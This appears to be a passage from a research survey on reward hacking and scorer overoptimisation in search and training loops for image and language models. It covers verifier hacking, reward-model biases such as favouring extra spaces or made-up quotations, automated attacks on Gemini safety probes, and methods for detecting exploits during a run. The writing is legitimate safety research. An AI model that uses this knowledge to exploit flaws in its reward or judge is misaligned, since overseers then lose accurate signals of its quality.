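A diffusion model creates an image by gradually removing noise from a random starting pattern. If no further randomness enters the process, the starting pattern determines the image, so a search can try many starting patterns and keep the one whose image scores highest. In *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the learned scorer a "verifier" and refer to overfitting to its biases as "verifier hacking".

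Selecting images of a requested class by their classifier scores improved a standard measure of how recognisable the images were, but the set of images became less varied as the search grew. The classifier scored each image separately, so it could not reward variety.

They then searched for images to match 200 written prompts, using the image model FLUX.1-dev. The table shows the results of choosing from about 96 images per prompt. The aesthetic score predicts how people would rate an image's appearance, and CLIPScore measures how well the image matches the prompt. A separate language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, graded the results from 0 to 100 on five qualities. The combined verifier averaged each image's ranks on aesthetic score, CLIPScore and ImageReward, a model of general human preferences.

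| Verifier used for selection | Aesthetic score | CLIPScore | Separate grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.79 | 0.71 | 84.29 |
| Aesthetic score | 6.38 | 0.69 | 86.04 |
| CLIPScore | 5.68 | 0.82 | 86.15 |
| Combined | 6.06 | 0.77 | 88.18 |

Selecting images for either appearance or match to the prompt slightly weakened the other. The grade from a separate image model rose in both cases, though human grades might differ. Ma and colleagues point out that their search leaves the diffusion model unchanged, so it can select only images that the model could already produce. This limits how much the selection can damage the images.

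The verifiers did more harm on a second benchmark, which tests whether details such as colour and texture match the prompt. Selecting for aesthetic score lowered the texture score from 0.629 to 0.583, while selecting with ImageReward raised it to 0.736. The combined verifier reached 0.720. Adding the aesthetic score to the combination made it worse than ImageReward alone on this task, so combining verifiers does not always help.

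Ma and colleagues also tried a local search, which tests small changes to the current noise, moves to the best result and repeats. It preserved more variety when they selected images by class. But on the 200 prompts, both the verifier's scores and the separate grades were lower than with independent draws. With the aesthetic verifier, for example, local search had a verifier score of 6.33 and a separate grade of 85.90. The prompt results are consistent with weaker optimisation and do not show that local search avoids the verifier's mistakes. *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models for Infrared Data Generation* (2025) nevertheless adopts local search to protect against verifier hacking, citing Ma and colleagues.

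In *Scaling Image and Video Generation via Test-Time Evolutionary Search*, He, Liang and colleagues (2025) used a method closer to the loop described at the start. The method, EvoSearch, selects parents by tournament and mutates both the starting noise and partly finished images. They say earlier methods overoptimise the reward and lose diversity, and report that EvoSearch's results are more varied and also do well on measures it did not optimise.

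In one illustration, EvoSearch found every high-reward region of a simple two-dimensional problem, while other methods found only some. The reward was an exact formula for the target, so the illustration tests how widely the method searches but cannot test whether it resists a faulty scorer.

*Inference-time Scaling of Diffusion Models through Classical Search* (2025) warns that people could use the selected images to attack verifiers, but says the images could also help train more robust verifiers.

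### Training an image model on flawed rewards

Reinforcement learning can move further from the original outputs because it changes the model's weights. Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, trained versions of the image model Janus-Pro with one billion and seven billion parameters, mostly for about 3,000 steps. They compared four rewards:

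- **HPS**, a model of human preferences between images.
- **GDino**, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present.
- **ORM**, a model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt.
- **HPS and GDino together.**

Each reward mainly improved the measures most similar to it. Training on HPS produced vivid, oversaturated images that matched their prompts less well, and the measures began to collapse shortly after step 1,200. Training on GDino or ORM produced simple scenes that centred on the requested objects but scored lower for appearance. Combining HPS and GDino gave steadier, more moderate improvements, but the colours were still oversaturated.

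Deformed images also appeared with all four rewards, including warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body joined to a bear's head. To find out why, the researchers assembled 202 pairs of images. Both images in a pair were for the same prompt, but only one had such a defect. HPS scored the clean image higher in 108 pairs and the defective one higher in 94. GDino and ORM gave both images the same score in more than 70% of pairs.

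These results suggest that artifacts can spread in two ways. Oversaturation is an exploit, because HPS gives strong colours higher scores. The deformities look more like damage that the rewards did not penalise. They could have spread alongside features that earned a reward, or appeared as training eroded abilities that no reward helped preserve. Hong and colleagues describe the deformities as exploitation of a loophole, but near-equal scores on the pairs do not show that deformities raised the reward.

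The proposed remedy is an additional reward called ArtifactReward. To compute it, the researchers ask a general vision-language model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B-Instruct, whether an image contains unrealistic artifacts, and use the probability of "no" as the score. They optimised this prompt on about 200 labelled images, keeping the versions that best predicted the labels. The final detector scored the clean image higher in 161 of the 202 pairs and the defective one higher in 39, with two ties.

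The next table gives GPT-4o's realism ratings for the trained models' images, where higher is better. T2I-R1 is an existing method that combines HPS, GDino, ORM and a model that answers questions about images.

| Reward | Small model, reward alone | Small model, with detector | Large model, reward alone | Large model, with detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 0.355 | – | 0.547 | – |
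| HPS | 0.452 | 0.576 | 0.475 | 0.661 |
| GDino | 0.410 | 0.555 | 0.517 | 0.630 |
| ORM | 0.475 | 0.560 | 0.580 | 0.636 |
| HPS and GDino | 0.481 | 0.577 | 0.570 | 0.647 |
| T2I-R1 | 0.495 | 0.558 | 0.593 | 0.645 |

The detector improved realism in all ten comparisons. GPT-4o's beauty ratings fell whenever HPS was among the rewards, probably because the colours became less exaggerated.

Realism fell below its starting level only when the large model trained on HPS or GDino alone. In the other cases it rose despite the flawed rewards, but by less than it did with the detector. Comparing those results only with the untrained model would have missed the problem. GPT-4o's ratings cannot replace human judgement, and the detector is itself a learned scorer. It scored the defective image higher in about one pair in five, so longer training could favour deformities that it fails to detect.

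### Higher scores or a majority takeover?

None of these studies tracked the share of candidates with a particular artifact from round to round. The evolved digits are the strongest case for a takeover, because unrecognisable images filled the archive, but the researchers judged this by eye. The other studies show inflated scores, reduced quality or recurring defects, but don't establish that one artifact appeared in most candidates.

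| Study | Population | Scorer | Rounds | Artifact | Independent check | Majority takeover measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | One image per class | Image classifier | 200 to 20,000 generations | Class features without the object | Researchers' inspection | No count, but apparent for digits |
| Pan and colleagues | One essay at a time | GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 | 5 | None identified | Human graders | No, only inflated scores |
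| *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback* | Archive of 20 or 100 places | Language model or embedding model | 2,000 steps | Near-copies of the query, with the embedding model | Human raters | No |
| *More Convincing, Not More Correct* | 16 programs per problem | Language-model judges | 1 | None identified | Unit tests | No, only excess acceptance |
| Ma and colleagues | About 96 images per prompt | Aesthetic score, CLIPScore and others | 1, or repeated local steps | Bias towards appearance or prompt match | Gemini and unused verifiers | No, only changes in scores |
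| Hong and colleagues | Model's distribution of images | HPS, GDino, ORM and combinations | About 3,000 training steps | Oversaturation and deformities | GPT-4o and visual inspection | No |

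## When does a rising score stop meaning a better result?

A score can rise without a matching improvement because the winning candidate was lucky or because the scorer overrates something about it. Testing the winner on fresh cases removes the effect of luck, but if the same scorer rates those cases, it will overrate the same thing again.

### The winner's luck

Suppose a search compares 100 prompts on a suite of 50 questions, and each prompt would answer 70% of such questions correctly in the long run. In just over half of such searches, the best prompt gets at least 43 right, or 86%, by chance. Each prompt's score is neither too high nor too low on average, but the search picks the winner for its high score, so the winner's score usually overstates its accuracy. Decision theorists call this the optimiser's curse.

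On 50 new questions, the same prompt would get 35 right on average. A suite of 500 questions would reduce the inflation, but the best of the 100 prompts would still score about 75%. These figures assume each prompt's luck is independent. Prompts with a common ancestor tend to fail the same questions, so there are fewer separate chances of a lucky score.

If the prompts really differ in quality, the winner is partly good and partly lucky. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, give a formula for the case in which quality and noise are independent and both follow bell curves. The share of a candidate's lead that reflects real quality is then

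variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of noise).

Suppose the prompts' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 3 percentage points around 70%. A 50-question suite adds noise with a standard deviation of about 6.5 points, so only 18% of a prompt's lead over the average is real. The best of 100 prompts would appear to score about 88%, but its true accuracy would be about 73%, still above average. In this model, a higher score always predicts at least a slightly better prompt. Noise therefore reduces the gain from selection but never lowers quality, so a fall in quality must have another cause.

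If every round of optimisation uses the same 50 questions, a rewritten prompt that produces answers similar to its parent's will keep most of whatever its parent's score gained by luck. Over several rounds, the search gradually overfits to those questions. Using new questions in each round prevents this, but a loop that stores a candidate's first score and never measures it again may still keep choosing a parent whose first score was high by luck.

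### The search for better Gemini probes

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in a search for better probes. A probe is a small classifier that reads a language model's internal activity, in this case to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The search system, AlphaEvolve, used a program-writing loop like the one described at the start to improve the code that defined and trained the probe. It tried about 2,500 designs, scored by a weighted error rate on labelled validation data rather than by a learned scorer. The score was still noisy because a probe starts training from random weights, so the same design can score differently each time.

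The validation error dropped sharply early in the search. Kramár and colleagues attribute this drop to "climbing randomness", meaning that the search had selected lucky starting weights. On test data, the final design improved less than the validation results had suggested, with a weighted error of 2.53% compared with 3.53% for the original design.

Luck may not explain the whole shortfall, since the search and the final test weighted the errors differently and used different kinds of data. Some of the gain was probably real, because the final design beat the original in more than 96% of comparisons when the researchers resampled their training runs. They reduced the noise by training each design from several random starts. To judge whether reducing it further was worthwhile, they also tried simulating a simplified search in which each program had a random true improvement and a random measurement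 error.

The final comparison used the run with the lowest validation error out of 100 random starts for each probe design. On average, this run's test error was 0.8 percentage points lower than that of the run with the median validation error. Choosing the run with the lowest test error would have lowered the error by about 2.1 points, though luck inflates that figure. For one design, choosing by validation error slightly raised the test error.

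In the same project, the researchers also used AlphaEvolve to improve prompts that attack the classifiers. In early runs, it sometimes produced extremely long attacks that crashed the servers, and the scoring counted a missing response as a success. Testing on new requests would not have exposed this mistake, because these attacks would have scored just as well on them. The researchers had to change the rule so that a missing response counted as a failure.

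### Overrating a rare output

Wahi's example with five possible outputs shows how a search can improve results at first and then ruin them. The table gives the complete example, with two alternative scorers, A and B.

| Output | Share of the generator's outputs | True quality | Score from A | Score from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| b | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| c | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
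| d | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| e | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Scorer A scores the three common outputs almost correctly but scores d and e far too high. Best-of-n returns output c if at least one of the n draws is c and none is d or e. The chance that no draw is d or e is 0.96ⁿ, and the chance that every draw is a or b is 0.80ⁿ, so best-of-n returns c with probability 0.96ⁿ − 0.80ⁿ. The same reasoning gives the other shares.

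| n | Average score from A | Average true quality | Share of c | Share of d | Share of e |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 16% | 3.5% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 44% | 13% | 2% |
| 8 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 55% | 24% | 4% |
| 16 | 0.85 | 0.63 | 49% | 40% | 8% |
| 32 | 0.90 | 0.49 | 27% | 58% | 15% |
| 64 | 0.93 | 0.35 | 7% | 65% | 27% |
| 256 | 0.98 | 0.18 | under 0.1% | 28% | 72% |

Up to n = 8, selection mainly replaces the worthless output a with the excellent output c. Then d displaces c, and later e displaces d. With 87 or more draws, the results are worse than with no selection, although the score has risen throughout. As calculated earlier, four rounds of tournaments with four entrants are enough to reach the last row.

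At n = 4, the average score and the average quality differ by only 0.02. An audit at that point would find the scorer well calibrated and would not reveal what happens at n = 64. Drawing more outputs at n = 256 and rating them with A would only confirm the score of 0.98, because that score is not due to chance. Similarly, Wahi points out that testing a prompt on new questions with the same judge can show that the prompt has memorised its test cases, but not that the judge has a blind spot.

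Two further measurements can separate luck from overrating. Suppose a prompt scores 86 during the search. The same judge gives it 78 on new questions, and accountants find that 70% of those answers are correct. About 8 points of the original score were luck, and another 8 are overrating. This works only if the judge and the accountants use the same scale. It also helps to check how much the judge overrated the starting prompt, because a scorer that adds 8 points to every candidate still ranks them correctly.

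### Overrating a common output

With scorer B, average true quality falls immediately, from 0.31 at n = 1 to 0.18 at n = 2, 0.05 at n = 4 and 0.003 at n = 8, while the average score rises from 0.75 to 0.90. B gives its highest score to output a, which is worthless and makes up half of the generator's outputs.

Scorer A's largest error is overrating e by 0.90, and scorer B's is overrating a by the same amount. Because e is rare and a is common, an ordinary sample of outputs would reveal B's error more readily than A's.

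Wahi also modelled a prompt that could shift the distribution of outputs only by a limited amount. With scorer A, true quality was still 0.60 at the strongest permitted shift, because the prompt could not concentrate the outputs on e. With scorer B, it fell to 0.04. Restricting a search can therefore stop it from reaching a rare exploit, but does little against one that is already common.

### The original overoptimisation curves

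The best-known measurements of overoptimisation, the stage at which the score still rises while the target falls, date from 2022. Gao and colleagues needed far more ratings than they could afford to collect from people, so they used a reward model with six billion parameters instead. In each of 100,000 pairs of answers, the answer this model scored higher was labelled as the better one. The researchers trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then optimised a language model's answers against a small reward model and measured the result with the large one, whose score is called the reference score below.

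They plotted the reference score against KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimised distribution of outputs has moved from the starting one. To calculate it, take the logarithm of the ratio of each output's new probability to its old one, then average these logarithms using the new probabilities. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. For best-of-n, they used the formula

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n,

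which gives about 6 nats for n = 1,000 and 10 nats for n = 60,000.

If d is the square root of the KL divergence, the gain in the reference score followed these curves:

- **Best-of-n:** d(α − βd)
- **Reinforcement learning:** d(α − β log d)

The constants α and β depend on the reward model and its training data. The reference score rises faster at first when α is larger and starts to decline earlier when β is larger. Under the best-of-n formula, the score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting level at four times the peak's KL divergence. Under the formula for reinforcement learning, it returns to that level at about 7.4 times the peak's KL divergence. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and its prediction held when they tested it with up to 60,000 answers per question.

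Larger reward models and more training data gave better reference scores. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimisation because its reference score started higher, but that score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller model's.

Reinforcement learning used much more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same improvement, so equal divergences do not mean equal amounts of optimisation. The two methods looked more alike when the researchers plotted the reference score against the small reward model's score. In their setup, adding a KL penalty to the reinforcement-learning reward helped no more than stopping training earlier would have, though they warn that this result could depend on the training settings.

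Simple Gaussian noise cannot explain these curves, because with such noise the reference score would have kept rising with the small model's score. Either the noise had a different form or the reward models made systematic mistakes. The experiments used GPT-3 models and noise-free labels from another reward model, so the fitted constants are a poor guide to current systems judged by people.

### How much optimisation the data can support

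Gao and colleagues varied the amount of training data but found no clean rule for its effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simplified model in which the true rewards of possible answers follow a bell curve. The average gain in true reward cannot exceed

σ √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here σ is the standard deviation of the true rewards, K is the permitted KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons used to train the scorer, and p is the chance that a given answer is relevant to a given question. The smaller of the two terms in the brackets sets the limit. When K is small, further optimisation can help. Once K exceeds log(1 + 2pM), no method can get a larger gain from the data.

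For example, 10,000 comparisons with p = 1% give a limit of about 5.3 nats, which best-of-n reaches at around n = 545. The 1% is an invented value, because p is only a rough stand-in for how well comparisons on one question carry over to another. With p = 1, increasing the data 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, raises the ceiling on the gain by only 37%.

Aouad and colleagues tested the predicted effect of M using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the reference and scorers of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. They drew 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions and recorded the highest reference score that best-of-n reached with each scorer. The peak gain grew roughly as √(log M). For the smallest scorer, this curve explained 99.2% of the variation, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in M. A curve in log M explained 99.0%, and the difference from √(log M) was not statistically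 significant. With the two larger scorers and noise-free labels, √(log M) fitted significantly better than log M.

The rule held approximately when noise changed a third of the labels. It also held when the researchers replaced best-of-n with a gradual reweighting of the answers, an idealised form of reinforcement learning. But they increased M by adding questions, always with 300 comparisons each. The datasets ranged from two questions to 1,000, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of more comparisons from that of more varied questions. The researchers did not use human preferences or train a language model on the scores.

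The new rule improves on the earlier curves by linking how much optimisation is useful to how much data the scorer was trained on. It describes the height of the peak but not the decline after it. Finding the peak in these experiments still required the reference model, which served as an independent check.

### Does the curve have to turn down?

An imperfect scorer does not always produce a rise followed by a fall. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, distinguish four possibilities as selection becomes stronger:

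- True quality keeps improving, as it does with a scorer that merely adds a constant.
- It improves and then declines, as with scorer A.
- It declines and then improves, for instance if polished but wrong answers score well and correct answers score slightly better.
- It declines from the start, as with scorer B.

They compare the problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated what the item is worth.

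Their main theorem states that under best-of-n and some related methods, average quality has at most one turning point for any true reward that is bounded and never negative. This needs a further condition. For best-of-n, it is enough that quality changes direction at most once as the score increases. Suppose instead that, in order of increasing score, the first 50% of outputs are worthless (quality 0), the next 49% are perfect (quality 1), the next 0.99% are worthless and the top 0.01% are perfect. Average quality is then 0.49 at n = 1, 0.93 at n = 6, 0.06 at n = 500 and 0.99 at n = 50,000, so it has two turning points. Without the condition, average quality can therefore rise again after it has peaked and fallen.

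When there is a single peak, its position can be calculated from a sample of outputs that have both a score and an independent measure of quality. Khalaf and colleagues call their method HedgeTune. It first converts each score to a percentile u between 0 and 1. If r(u) is the average true quality at that percentile, best-of-n gives an average quality of

∫₀¹ r(u) n uⁿ⁻¹ du.

HedgeTune finds the n at which increasing n slightly would no longer raise this value. It can also tune soft best-of-n, which draws n candidates and picks one at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to be picked. A setting called the inverse temperature controls how strongly the score affects the choice. At zero, every candidate is equally likely to be picked, and at very high values the method becomes ordinary best-of-n.

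In one experiment, the researchers took 60,000 responses to a single prompt and made the scorer agree with the true reward except among the top 5% of scores, where they reversed the relationship. From about n = 50, tuned soft selection achieved roughly 10% more true reward than best-of-n. In another experiment, the researchers trained small reward models on the preferences of an established reward model, which supplied the true reward. Tuning avoided the decline in true reward in cases where there was one. If the score and the true reward conflicted throughout, the best setting was to ignore the score.

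HedgeTune can correct only for errors that appear in its sample. In Wahi's example, a sample of 100 outputs would contain no copy of e 61% of the time, though the more common d would usually give some warning. The calculation also assumes the generator stays the same. In a loop that rewrites its candidates, the percentiles and their true quality can change from round to round, so a single calibration may not stay accurate.

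### Does staying close to the starting point help?

Many methods limit KL divergence from the starting distribution because their designers hope the scorer is reliable near it. Best-of-n does this automatically, since its divergence cannot exceed log n − (n − 1)/n. With scorer A, the actual divergence is 1.11 nats at n = 8 (the limit is 1.20) and 4.17 nats at n = 256 (the limit is 4.55).

If the scorer's errors lie within a range of width M, a limit on KL divergence also limits how far the average score can drift from the average quality. Wahi shows that the gap between them can change by at most

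M √(KL/2).

Scorer A's errors run from −0.10 to 0.90, so M = 1. At n = 8, the bound allows the gap to change by up to 0.75, while the actual change is 0.10. The gap can never change by more than M, so the bound is useful only while the KL divergence is below 2. For best-of-n, the formula guarantees a KL divergence below 2 only up to n = 19.

A small shift in the distribution of outputs can exploit a scorer more than a large one. Wahi's counterexample has three equally common outputs, all with a true quality of zero. The scorer wrongly gives the second output 1 and the others 0, so the average score starts at 0.33. Changing the shares to 70%, 15% and 15% produces a KL divergence of 0.28 from the starting distribution, but lowers the average score to 0.15 because the second output becomes less common. Changing them to 33%, 40% and 27% produces a divergence of 0.013 and exploits the scorer's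 mistake, raising the average score to 0.40.

If the errors have no upper limit, even a tiny divergence can allow an enormous rise in the score. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove this in *Catastrophic Goodhart* for heavy-tailed scores, in which extreme values become rarer more slowly than any exponential curve. Suppose the chance of a score above t is 1/t³. A score above 1,000 then occurs once in a billion outputs. Making such scores occur 1% of the time raises the average by 15 points, with a divergence of 0.15 nats. Making scores above a million occur once in 100,000 outputs also raises the average by 15 points, but with a divergence of only 0.0003 nats. If those scores come from the scorer's errors, the average score has risen greatly while almost every output is the same as before. This does not show whether training would find such a solution.

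Simple selection also fails when the scorer's errors are heavy-tailed. Kwa and colleagues consider keeping only outputs that score above a threshold, when errors are independent of quality and have a much heavier tail than quality does. As the threshold rises, the average quality of the remaining outputs returns to the average before selection, because extreme scores almost always come from extreme errors. If the errors have a sufficiently light tail and quality has no upper limit, average quality instead grows without limit.

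That favourable result requires the errors to be independent of quality. In one of their examples, quality follows a bell curve and the errors average zero at every level of quality, but only outputs of middling quality have any error. A very high score then usually comes from a middling output with a large error, and the average quality of the selected outputs again returns to its starting level.

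Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models to see which case applies in practice. The scores of ordinary generated text looked light-tailed. They also searched for inputs with extreme scores, but using the best one 1% of the time would have required about 13 nats and raised the average score by less than 0.03. They could not search every possible input, and light-tailed scores suggest but do not prove that the errors are light-tailed too.

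If reward models generally have light-tailed errors, the declines that Gao and colleagues measured need another cause. Kwa and colleagues suggest that the errors depend on quality, so optimising for a large error also favours features that make an answer worse. Scorer A has errors of this kind, since the outputs it overrates most, d and e, are both much worse than c. Limiting the score to a fixed scale rules out the heavy-tailed case but does not solve this problem. A's scores never exceed 1, and true quality still falls to 0.18.

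## How can a takeover be detected during a run?

Finding the point where quality stops rising requires an independent check, but checking every candidate in every round is impractical in most loops. The alternatives are to check a sample or to watch for signs that are easier to measure, such as a phrase becoming more common or a second scorer's ratings diverging from the first's. Each of these methods can miss a takeover, and most can also flag a real improvement as one.

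### Searching the scorer for biases

Searching the scorer before the run can reveal some of its flaws. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) does this with an evolutionary loop whose candidates are descriptions of features, such as "Triple spaces between words".

To test a feature, a language model rewrites an answer to add the feature while changing as little else as possible. The feature's bias strength is the average difference in reward between the two versions. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, judges the same pairs. A feature counts as a bias if it raises the reward on average but the judge picks the answer with the feature less than half the time.

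The search has five steps:

1. Several open models answer questions on one topic, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. A language model compares the answers and proposes features that go with high rewards.
3. The loop tests each feature and keeps those that best combine a high reward with a low preference rate from the judge.
4. A language model writes variations on the surviving features, and the loop returns to step 3.
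5. The last survivors face a stricter test on new questions with three different rewriting models. The researchers then remove duplicates and features that people would not mind.

The researchers ran this search on Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, which then led the RewardBench 2 benchmark. The search produced 17 candidate biases across 7 of 20 topics. On held-out test questions, 10 of the 17 were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge.

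The most surprising bias was in favour of extra spaces between words. One of the sampled answers contained a typo, so the language model proposed spelling errors as a feature. Spelling errors lowered the reward by 0.40 points on average, and the next variation, repeated words, lowered it by 0.76. But extra spaces raised the reward by 0.91 points and triple spaces raised it by 0.41, although the judge preferred the triple-spaced version only 3% of the time. The bias appeared on most of the conversational topics that call for plain text.

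On questions about made-up events, the search found that unsourced quotations from named officials could raise the reward. The researchers suspected a broader bias towards specific, plausible but false details about the event, and wrote a description of that bias themselves. Such details raised the reward by 2.52 points on average, but the judge preferred them about 16% of the time. Another candidate was falsely claiming to have run a search, which resembles the claim to have checked the tax code in the earlier example.

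To find out what the method misses, Wang and colleagues planted biases for three features: an opening such as "Sure", section headers and lists. They ran ten trials per setting and tested only the initial proposals, not the full loop. The language model could propose the planted feature even when random noise in the rewards was much larger than the bias. The share of sampled answers with the feature mattered more, and detection worked best when many answers had it and many did not.

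Later rounds can find features that the sampled answers lack. Triple spaces appeared in 0.0% of the sampled answers, so the loop could find them only by varying other features. When every version tested 320 features, five rounds gave better results than three, and three better than one. The researchers ran each version only once, so this ranking is tentative.

Some biases found by the search may involve features that the loop never produces, so an exposure audit should follow it. The search may also have missed some biases, since it found nothing on 13 of the 20 topics. It should use the loop's own questions, because the reward model favoured lists in how-to guides but not across a broad mixture of questions.

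The judge can cause false alarms. For example, one of the 17 candidates is advice to see a mental health professional if belief in a conspiracy theory is causing distress, which many people would not call a flaw. Rewriting can also cause false alarms if adding a feature changes something else in the answer. Using three rewriting models reduces that risk but does not remove it.

### Checking a random sample

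The most direct measure during a run is an independent check of a random sample of candidates from each round. If a share p of the candidates contain an artifact, a sample of n includes none of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A 95% chance of finding at least one therefore requires a sample of 29 candidates if 10% contain an artifact and 299 if 1% do.

These figures assume a very large population and reviewers who always recognise the artifact. In a population of 100, a sample of 25 candidates is enough if ten carry the artifact, but 95 are needed if only one does. If reviewers notice the artifact only half the time, they need 59 candidates instead of 29. In a prompt search, the sample must cover different prompts, because 29 answers from one prompt count as only one candidate.

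Checking winners reveals the scorer's mistakes sooner than checking random candidates. Suppose 1% of candidates carry the artifact and always outscore the rest. In tournaments of four, they make up 3.9% of the winners, so 75 winners are as likely to include one as 299 random candidates. But luck inflates the winners' scores, and a sample of winners may contain few candidates without the artifact for comparison. It is worth also checking a random sample, which provides that comparison.

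Measuring a change in quality takes more answers than spotting a phrase. Reviewers must check about 150 answers from before a fall and 150 from after it to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 75% to 60% correct, with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. With 29 answers, the standard error is about 9 percentage points, so an audit that small will often show rises and falls that did not happen.

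Wahi's production system reserves some test cases at the start and warns when the pass rate rises on the other cases but not on the reserved ones. In the largest suite, the pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 cases used for optimisation and by 10.5 points, or two additional passes, on the 19 reserved cases. The other suites reserved only four to eight cases. With four cases, the rate moves in steps of 25 points, so a real improvement of 5 points will usually leave it unchanged and trigger a false alarm. Because the same judge scores both sets, the rule also misses flaws that the judge fails to detect.

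### Tracking named features

Once a feature has been identified, a program can count the candidates that contain it in each round. A text search can find a fixed phrase, but a tone or a type of claim requires a classifier, whose errors make the count unreliable while the feature is still rare. If the classifier wrongly flags 2% of the candidates without an artifact, an artifact in 1% of the population will appear to be in about 3%, and about two thirds of the flagged candidates will not have it.

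The names of the features to track can come from a bias search, reviewers' notes or words that have become more frequent since the first round. Tracking misses any feature that nobody has named. It is especially likely to overlook a missing instruction, such as the tax rules that the optimiser deleted in one of Wahi's incidents.

A rising count can also be a false alarm, since other features besides exploits spread. After using the Price equation to isolate the effect of selection, the next step is to compare how strongly the feature predicts survival with how strongly it predicts quality. For example, 40% of prompts with a phrase might become parents, compared with 10% of the rest, while accountants find 61% of answers correct with the phrase and 60% without it. Prompts with the phrase are then selected far more often, but their answers are hardly better, which is what an exploit would produce.

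Hitchhiking can distort this comparison, because an exploit that happens to start in a good prompt will appear to improve quality. The rewriting test from the bias search avoids this distortion if the independent check is also applied to both versions of each candidate.

### Lineages and diversity

A loop that records each candidate's parents can measure how concentrated the population has become without scoring anything again. If s₁, s₂ and so on are the shares of the population descended from each founder, the effective number of lineages is

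1 / (s₁² + s₂² + …).

Twenty equal lineages give an effective number of 20, while one lineage with 90% of the population and ten with 1% each give about 1.2. A program can also measure diversity in the text itself by converting each candidate into an embedding and averaging the distances between the embeddings.

Both measures also fall when a search converges on a real improvement. If they collapse within a few rounds, drift is an unlikely cause, but either an improvement or an exploit could be responsible.

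Neither measure has to fall during a takeover, because a short phrase can appear in many lineages through merging or reinvention while the rest of each prompt stays different. Concentration is therefore a reason to check what the surviving candidates have in common, but it is too weak a sign to justify stopping the run.

### Control scorers

A control scorer rates the candidates but does not affect which ones survive. Renz, Van Rompaey and colleagues (2019), in *On failure modes in molecule generation and optimization*, used two control scorers in searches for molecules that would act on a chosen biological target. All the scorers were random forests (collections of decision trees), and a molecule's score was the share of trees that predicted it would be active.

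The researchers divided the data for each target into two halves and trained three scorers:

- **The optimisation scorer** learned from the first half and guided the search.
- **The model control** learned from the same half but started from a different random seed.
- **The data control** learned from the second half.

Renz and colleagues ran three search methods ten times on each of three targets. The optimisation score rose above both control scores for every combination of method and target, and the data control's score sometimes stagnated or fell. Because the model control had learned from the same data as the optimised scorer, they attributed its gap to quirks of the particular trained forest. The gap with the data control was larger, and they took this as evidence that peculiarities of the training data mattered more. The optimised molecules also came to resemble the first half of the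 data more than the second. Renz and colleagues recommended stopping a search when the control scores stop rising.

Langevin, Vuilleumier and Bianciotto (2022), in *Explaining and avoiding failure modes in goal-directed generation of small molecules*, objected that the optimisation scorer and the data control scorer might have disagreed before any search began. They set aside a tenth of the molecules and added close chemical variants to get more high-scoring examples. On these ordinary molecules, the average gap between the two scores grew with the optimisation score and reached about 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. For one target, molecules that the optimisation scorer rated between 0.5 and 0.6 got less than 0.2 from the data control.

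Simply choosing high-scoring molecules from the original data would therefore have produced a gap between optimisation and control scores, much like the winner's curse. The researchers calculated the range of control scores to expect at each optimisation score, and the control scores in the searches did not fall below that range. For two of the three targets, ordinary high-scoring molecules also resembled the first half of the data more than the second.

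They then built two tasks on which the scorers agreed in advance. For one, they paired similar molecules and split each pair between the halves. For the other, they used more trees and required each final branch to cover at least three molecules. No major gap appeared during either search. But they also started these searches from the molecules they had set aside rather than a general collection, so the experiment cannot show how much each change contributed.

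Langevin and colleagues accept that searches may still exploit scorers' biases. Even in their new tasks, one search method produced implausible molecules with repeated rings and long chains joined by bonds between sulphur atoms. The control scores rose along with the optimisation score, so they did not reveal the problem.

If one scorer rates a molecule 0.6 and an equally accurate one rates it 0.2, the high score is unreliable, whether or not the search caused the disagreement. The gap shows that the search has made matters worse only if it is larger than the gap for ordinary candidates with the same score, so the ordinary gap has to be measured before the run. The original datasets contained only 667 to 842 molecules each, so reserving half of one for a control scorer made the optimisation scorer less accurate.

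In a text loop, a judge from another model family can serve as the control. It will miss flaws that both judges share, and it may raise a false alarm when one of them handles a certain kind of good answer badly. If the judges use different scales, comparing their rankings is safer than subtracting their scores.

### Signals inside the reward model

A reward model converts each answer into a long list of numbers, called a representation, before it calculates a score. Two answers can have the same score but very different representations. Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024) used this difference in InfoRM, a reward model with an information bottleneck, which compresses the representation to keep mainly what helps predict people's preferences. They found that overoptimised answers tended to be outliers in the compressed representation, and proposed an index of this separation as a warning sign.

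A loop could apply the same idea by recording the representations of answers from the starting population. It would set a distance threshold that only 1% of those answers exceed, then track the share of answers that exceed it in later rounds. If that share rises to 20%, the loop is producing answers unlike those it started with. This requires access to the reward model's internal activity, which a judge behind a commercial interface usually does not provide.

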